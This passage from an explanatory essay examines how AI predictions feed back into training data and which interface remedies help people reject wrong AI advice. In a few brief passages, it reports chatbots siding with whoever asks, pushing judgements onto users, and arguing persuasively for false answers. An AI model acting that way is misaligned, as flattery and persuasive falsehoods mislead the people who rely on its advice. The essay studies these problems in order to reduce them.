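The study that Ensign and colleagues cite as having "empirically shown" such runaway loops, by Lum and Isaac (2016), is also a simulation. It used real Oakland records and the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, to work out where police would have gone. Ensign and colleagues tested the same algorithm over a simulated year. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right ratio, but with the correction they fluctuated around that ratio.

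Neither study followed a police force that used the software. A real force also answers emergency calls and has commanders who can ignore a prediction. Researchers could test whether the loop occurs in practice by comparing police records with surveys of crime victims, before and after a force adopts the software.

### Clinical models that learn from their own success

A model that helps doctors save lives can also make the training data for the next model misleading. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients as likely to die, and doctors respond to the warnings and save five of them. The records now contain five patients with dangerous symptoms who survived, so a model trained on those records will rate the symptoms as slightly less dangerous.

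Adam and colleagues mention a model that learned from real medical data to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated these patients more intensively, and more of them survived. No AI had influenced that treatment, but good advice from an AI could distort the records in the same way.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this feedback loop with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and doctors prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors it correctly identified fell from 44% to 27%. Performance then levelled off.

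The drop is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and they may not account for all of it. The researchers also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had rightly cleared, and that these patients died. Because most patients survive, even 1% adds a noticeable number of deaths among people who had looked healthy. Removing or marking treated patients in the training data mostly restored one measure of performance, but not the share of survivors correctly cleared.

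The problem can spread to models for other conditions. In another simulation, doctors used one model to prevent kidney injuries, which also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model for predicting deaths was then trained on the altered records. Only 18 of 1,074 deaths had been prevented, but the share of survivors the new model correctly identified fell from 63% to 58%.

Such a fall may be a sign that doctors are saving patients, but a hospital could misread it as a reason to switch the first model off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the opposite danger, where a model harms patients but stays accurate after a hospital adopts it. The false prediction of death that leads doctors to withhold treatment is an example. Hospitals therefore need to check whether patients do better with the model, because its accuracy doesn't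 measure this. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) suggests comparing patients just above and just below the risk score at which treatment starts. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the treatment, and the method can be used with a model that keeps changing.

Hospitals may still benefit from retraining their models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised its accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. Because this was a simulation, the predictions presumably didn't influence anyone's care, so the result shows how much retraining can help when there is no feedback loop.

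### When staff overrule the score

All these loops weaken if staff notice the AI's mistakes and overrule it. The best-known field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child mistreatment. A risk score summarises hundreds of pieces of government data about the family, and the county strongly encourages an investigation when the score is very high.

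*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions made while a technical fault was causing the software to display wrong scores for some families. Workers had changed their decisions after the county introduced the scores, so they were taking them into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

This is encouraging, because these were real decisions and nobody had told the workers about the errors. It may not apply to the expense reviewers, though. The call workers had heard the allegation and could look at the family's data themselves, so they had evidence besides the score. They were also looking for help with a difficult decision, whereas someone who confirms hundreds of labels a day may only want to finish. And staff may find it easier to spot a score that is wrong because of a fault than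 one that is wrong because the model learned from biased records, since they may share the bias.

A hospital can also stop using a model. Vaid and colleagues mention a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which its users shut down after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patients it had to assess. That change was sudden, whereas staff would have less reason to notice a model getting slightly worse with each retraining.

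Each time staff correctly overrule an AI, they add to the records a decision that didn't come from the AI. An organisation can also collect such decisions by having staff handle some cases without the AI. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of risk scores in child protection, in which workers saw the scores for some households but not for others. A household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The trial was meant to measure how the scores affected decisions and children, but it also produced records that the scores didn't directly influence, from the households whose scores workers didn't see. Developers could use these records to train a later model, or auditors could use them to test the current one.

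### Beliefs as training data

The organisations in these examples retrain their AI systems on their own records. Some researchers think a similar loop could affect whole populations, because chatbots influence what people believe and developers train new chatbots on what people write.

For decisions shaped by AI to become data for later AI, people have to keep the beliefs they get from chatbots. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases in which people let an AI form, maintain or revise a belief for them. Under its definition, the person must hold the belief partly because of what the AI wrote, act on it, and continue to hold it later. If a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a complaint to her partner, that is only cognitive offloading. But if the chatbot adds that her partner was inconsiderate, and she starts an argument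 over it and later sees other things he does as disrespectful, she has offloaded a belief.

The paper has no data of its own, and its definition is hard to test because it first requires all three conditions, then says the first two may be enough. Researchers could still test the idea by randomly assigning people to chatbots that favour different views, then checking weeks later what they believe and do. If the groups no longer differed, that would be evidence against lasting offloading, at least for those views. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, a single correction reversed people's new beliefs.

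Pedreschi and colleagues make the broader claim that people and AI systems continually shape each other, which they call human-AI coevolution. They mostly discuss recommender systems and rely on other researchers' work. One study found that people who saw music recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more alike. In a traffic simulation, navigation apps increased travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them. These studies don't follow the loop through retraining. The general claim that influence runs both ways would be hard to refute, but researchers can test specific predictions, such as whether traffic gets worse once navigation app use passes a certain level.

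*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that feedback between people and language models will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. In its mathematical model, people estimate a quantity from their own observations and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinion. Each person then becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and the AI counts their opinion again.

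With N − 1 people and one AI, the group locks in if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and the group approaches the truth. With weights of 0.2, it is 4, and the group becomes certain too early.

The weight per person, λ₁, should shrink as the number of people grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Otherwise, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI averages people's beliefs instead of adding them up as separate evidence, λ₁ is about 1 / (N − 1). Lock-in then requires λ₂ to be above one, so people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

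"False" here means anything other than the exact truth, so the group's final belief can be false and still be close to the truth. If 100 people start with independent, unbiased observations, the error in their average will typically be a tenth of one person's error. Lock-in does more harm when people share a bias at the start, or when the facts change after everyone has become certain.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played people with opinions on four controversial topics. Another copy played an expert that summarised their opinions back to them. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one extreme. But the group received no new evidence, and the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert. Real people may be harder to sway than language models following instructions.

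Qiu and colleagues' evidence about real people comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT over a year. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a new version trained on more recent human data arrives. They found this change for ideas about morality, politics and religion at all three updates they could study. They also compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users before and after updates. The estimated effect was a loss of variety in all six versions of this analysis, but it was statistically significant in only two. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

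Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped. A new version may answer differently or be good at different tasks, and either could change what people ask. If variety fell just as much after updates that used no new human data, the proposed loop couldn't be the cause. AI companies are in the best position to check, because they know what went into each update and could also run randomised experiments.

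Studies of finished work have found that it became more uniform in some ways but not in others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had become 18.9% more varied on one standard measure, while sentence lengths varied as much as before. However, papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the previous decade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that people's submissions became more alike in syntax but not noticeably in meaning, though leaderboards gave them a reason to try something different.

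These results count against a general narrowing of expression and ideas, at least among researchers and people competing for a high rank. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because people can describe the same false belief in many ways. To test for lock-in directly, researchers could ask the same people about their beliefs before and after several model updates, include questions with known answers, and compare heavy chatbot users with people randomly assigned to use chatbots less.

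## What helps people think before they accept AI advice

Many of the loops described so far would weaken if people caught more of an AI's mistakes. A good remedy helps them reject wrong advice without making them reject much right advice. This gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 job applicants. If a remedy makes a manager reject an extra 1% of the AI's right answers, it must also make her reject at least an extra 9% of its wrong ones, or she will make more mistakes overall.

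Pay and immediate feedback made people more selective about accepting AI advice in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but few workplaces can mark every answer straight away. Other remedies come before or after the advice, or change the advice itself. The most promising ones make advice easier to check. Getting people to think first also helps some people, though it often leads to some good advice being rejected.

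### Getting people to think first

Someone who has already formed a view can compare the advice with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea under the name "cognitive forcing". The term comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and reason before they decide.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

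| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing undid a little under half of the damage. People followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time, down from 64%. But forcing barely changed overall accuracy, because it also seems to have made people slightly less likely to use right suggestions. A rough estimate from the averages is that when the AI was right, people chose correctly 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. This small loss cancelled most of the gain because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones.

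The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which is best. People rated the forcing designs slightly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. People who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design protects people from wrong advice.

Answering first doesn't always stop people from accepting bad advice either. Everyone in the art study described earlier answered first, but misleading advice still made them abandon about a third of their right answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. First answers are still worth recording, because organisations like the company with the expense claims need human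 judgements that the AI didn't influence.

### How much time people have

With open-ended work, the value of starting alone depends on the deadline. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. They had to decide whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the water. The company would deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

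A GPT-4o chatbot could answer questions about the documents. It was available for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for references to the documents and for judgements about how far to trust them, and lost points for mistakes and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
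|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The reversal between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between individual groups in the 30-minute column could be. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less than people who never had it. They correctly summarised about two documents afterwards, compared with three for those without it.

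People who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the company's offer, then added about two arguments in its favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies, which is a good use of an adviser. The researchers found no cases of the chatbot misrepresenting the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who start alone catch more mistakes. Starting alone did have a drawback when people were in a hurry, so a manager with ten minutes to decide may do better to ask the chatbot at once.

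Delaying a chatbot's answer may not prompt people to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people wrote texts or gave advice with the help of GPT-4o, which began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the delay didn't change how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the replies. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question.

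People rated the delayed answers as more thoughtful (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for answers given after two seconds), and many assumed the AI had been deliberating. So a pause meant to encourage doubt could make an answer more convincing, though trust ratings did not change significantly. Tan and colleagues didn't measure how people handled wrong answers. Waiting may have worked better in the meal experiment because people had a specific question and a picture to study for 30 seconds.

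*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests less demanding interruptions, such as a disclaimer or an extra click before an important decision. The warning in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment was much like a disclaimer, and its effect was not statistically significant.

### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation often makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, when it should help them find the flaw. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers. Links to sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

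A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A reader who works through the reasoning may notice the error, but that takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, explanations will raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) add that a tidy explanation satisfies people's desire for a definite answer, so they stop looking for problems.

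Accepting more of an AI's answers, right and wrong alike, can still improve a person's judgements, even if she gets no better at spotting its mistakes. If an explanation makes the manager accept 8% more of the answers from an AI that is right about 90 applicants in 100, she gains about seven correct judgements and loses about one. With an AI that is right half the time, she gains nothing overall.

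Explanations help people think before they accept AI advice when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, if a chatbot explains that a five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together and differ by a dollar, anyone can confirm it in seconds. But if a chatbot says that Monica drives an Alfa Romeo in a film, no explanation will help someone who can't remember the film check the answer.

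This may also explain a result that seems to count against cognitive forcing. In another experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing them the whole solution reduced it more. Withholding the rest may have made people think harder, but it also left them with less to check.

### Evidence people can read for themselves

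An AI can also show people the evidence behind its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents it had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

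| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The small differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance. People who had explanations read fewer documents but were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. The explanations did not clearly lead to overreliance, perhaps because people could compare them with the documents.

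People in all three groups were fairly selective. The car buyers described earlier accepted right advice about as often (72% of the time), but they also accepted 61% of the wrong advice. Access to evidence may partly explain the difference, but Warren and colleagues gave everyone the documents, so their experiment can't show how much the documents helped. People in their experiment could also opt for more research without having to do it, whereas the car buyers had to commit to an answer.

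The documents were one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked when chatbots linked to outside websites. Reading evidence takes time. A session with eight claims lasted about half an hour, including the questionnaires. In early trials without a time limit, some people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI. If people can judge a claim well from the documents alone, they may not need the AI's verdict.

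### Showing uncertainty and opposing arguments

Participants in the fact-checking study used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. A display of uncertainty helps people choose which advice to check only if the AI is well calibrated. If it isn't, the display can lead people to doubt correct advice and accept wrong advice.

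A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that doing so in the first person can reduce people's reliance on its answers. Welzel and Vincent report that the effect depends on the exact wording. A chatbot that opened every reply with "I'm not sure, but" would presumably lower trust in its right answers too.

The AI could also present arguments for and against each answer without giving a verdict. Xu and colleagues propose having several AI systems disagree openly, with one playing devil's advocate. In De Neys's model, this could start deliberation by strengthening a second intuition until it competes with the first. The article by Xu and colleagues is only a proposal, however, and chatbots can argue persuasively for false answers, as experiments by Jones and colleagues showed. A strong argument for the wrong answer could therefore persuade people to abandon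 the right one. A test would have to measure whether people choose the right answer more often, as well as whether they think for longer.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that is right about 90 of 100 applicants gives no advice on the 20 for whom its predictions are least certain. It would have been right about 12 of those, so it is right about 78 of the other 80. If the manager accepts its advice on those 80 and judges 14 of the remaining 20 correctly herself, the total is 92. If the remaining applicants are hard for her too and she judges only 10 correctly, the total is 88. Abstention therefore improves results only if the person does better than the AI on the cases it leaves out.

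Withholding advice on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight decisions. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six. The instructions said that the AI would advise when its input seemed beneficial, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. The study then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

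| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect differed significantly between people who rated themselves highly and everyone else, though the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among those who rated themselves highly. Before the first abstention, they accepted advice about equally often with both versions of the AI. Afterwards, acceptance fell only among those whose AI always advised. An exploratory analysis also suggested that abstention made the final answers of these self-rated experts more accurate, relative to its effect on everyone else.

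Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing advice. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

Each decision in this experiment had two equally good options, so accepting the advice improved an answer only if the person had first chosen a worse option. All the advice was sound, so the result doesn't show that abstention helps people recognise bad advice. If abstention only makes confident people more receptive, they would also accept more of an AI's mistakes, and the benefit would depend on how many mistakes the AI avoided by abstaining.

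### Questions after the answer

A prompt can get people to re-examine an AI's answer after they have seen it. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions that made users reason about an answer helped them recognise flawed claims. This is better than making people generally wary, because it improves their ability to tell good answers from bad.

A larger test with longer documents had a less clear result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

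People who examined assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and those who considered changes overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions. So the raw results don't establish that any of the questions helped people catch errors.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show that the assumption questions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback. But its ranking of the four groups is the reverse of the ranking in the raw results, and so is its comparison between drafts with and without errors. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round, in which case this analysis would suggest that the assumption questions helped.

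The prompts did not significantly increase people's reported workload. People found the two exercises most helpful when combined, though the combination did not produce the most accurate feedback. Welzel and Vincent tried a different kind of prompt, an interface that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. Only four people tested it, which is too few to tell whether it works.

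### Audits and second judgements

People can learn how far to trust an AI by testing it on cases with known answers, even when their ordinary work gives them no feedback. For example, a company could run its hiring AI on past applicants who have already stayed or left, provided the AI wasn't trained on their records. If it is right about 45 of 50, its true accuracy is probably between about 79% and 96%. If it is right about 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, giving people a figure like this seemed to stop them from treating agreement with the AI as a sign of its accuracy.

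The figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. The manager would learn more by auditing her past disagreements with the AI, because overriding it on yes-or-no questions helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. If she was right in four of 20 such cases, she should override the AI less, but if she was right in 15, she should trust herself more. Unlike a general warning, an audit can correct underreliance as well as overreliance.

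Companies can also ask for an independent second judgement. Suppose the AI is wrong about ten applicants in 100, and a colleague who is right 80% of the time judges them all without seeing its answers. If their mistakes are independent, the colleague will disagree with the AI about eight of its ten mistakes and 18 of its 90 right answers. After the colleague has judged all 100 applicants, someone has to look into 26 cases to find eight mistakes. This is a lot of work, but it may be worth it for cancer screening or dismissals.

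The second judgement loses much of its value if the colleague sees the AI's answer first. If she copies it half the time, she will flag only four of the ten mistakes. Asking the same chatbot again is a weak substitute, because it may well repeat its mistake. In the car study, two assessments from one model agreed and made people more willing to accept its advice, even when the advice was wrong. Describing a personal conflict from the other person's side is a better check. If the chatbot supports whichever side is asking, its support is little evidence of who is right.

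### Who benefits, and for how long

Remedies that demand effort may mainly help people who already like to think hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues compared how people with more and less of this trait did on the meals the AI got wrong.

| | More need for cognition | Less need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, immediate suggestion | 8% | 9% |
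| Right ingredient removed, forcing | 29% | 26% |
| Best replacement also chosen, immediate suggestion | 2% | 3% |
| Best replacement also chosen, forcing | 11% | 6% |

With forcing, people with more need for cognition and people with less both became much better at finding the right ingredient to replace, so forcing helped both groups notice the AI's mistake. Only those with more need for cognition clearly improved on the harder measure, which also required the best replacement, so forcing may have helped them more to find the best answer. In the psychiatric study, forcing was especially ineffective for people with little need for cognition. The effects of abstention also varied, depending on how skilled people thought they were, but their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

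A designer could offer different help to different people, but would have to know who needs which kind. Making evidence easier to read may be safer, because it reduces the effort of checking instead of asking people to put in more.

The experiments by Buçinca, Zhi, Warren, Ghosh and Wolczynski each lasted about 15 minutes to an hour, and none retested people later to see whether the effect lasted. It could well fade. Wolczynski and colleagues mention research on "alert fatigue", in which medical staff accept fewer recommendations when a system produces too many. People may similarly learn to click through a daily reflection prompt. Answering before seeing the AI's advice could instead become more useful over time, because it gives people the regular practice that Bainbridge wanted for plant operators.
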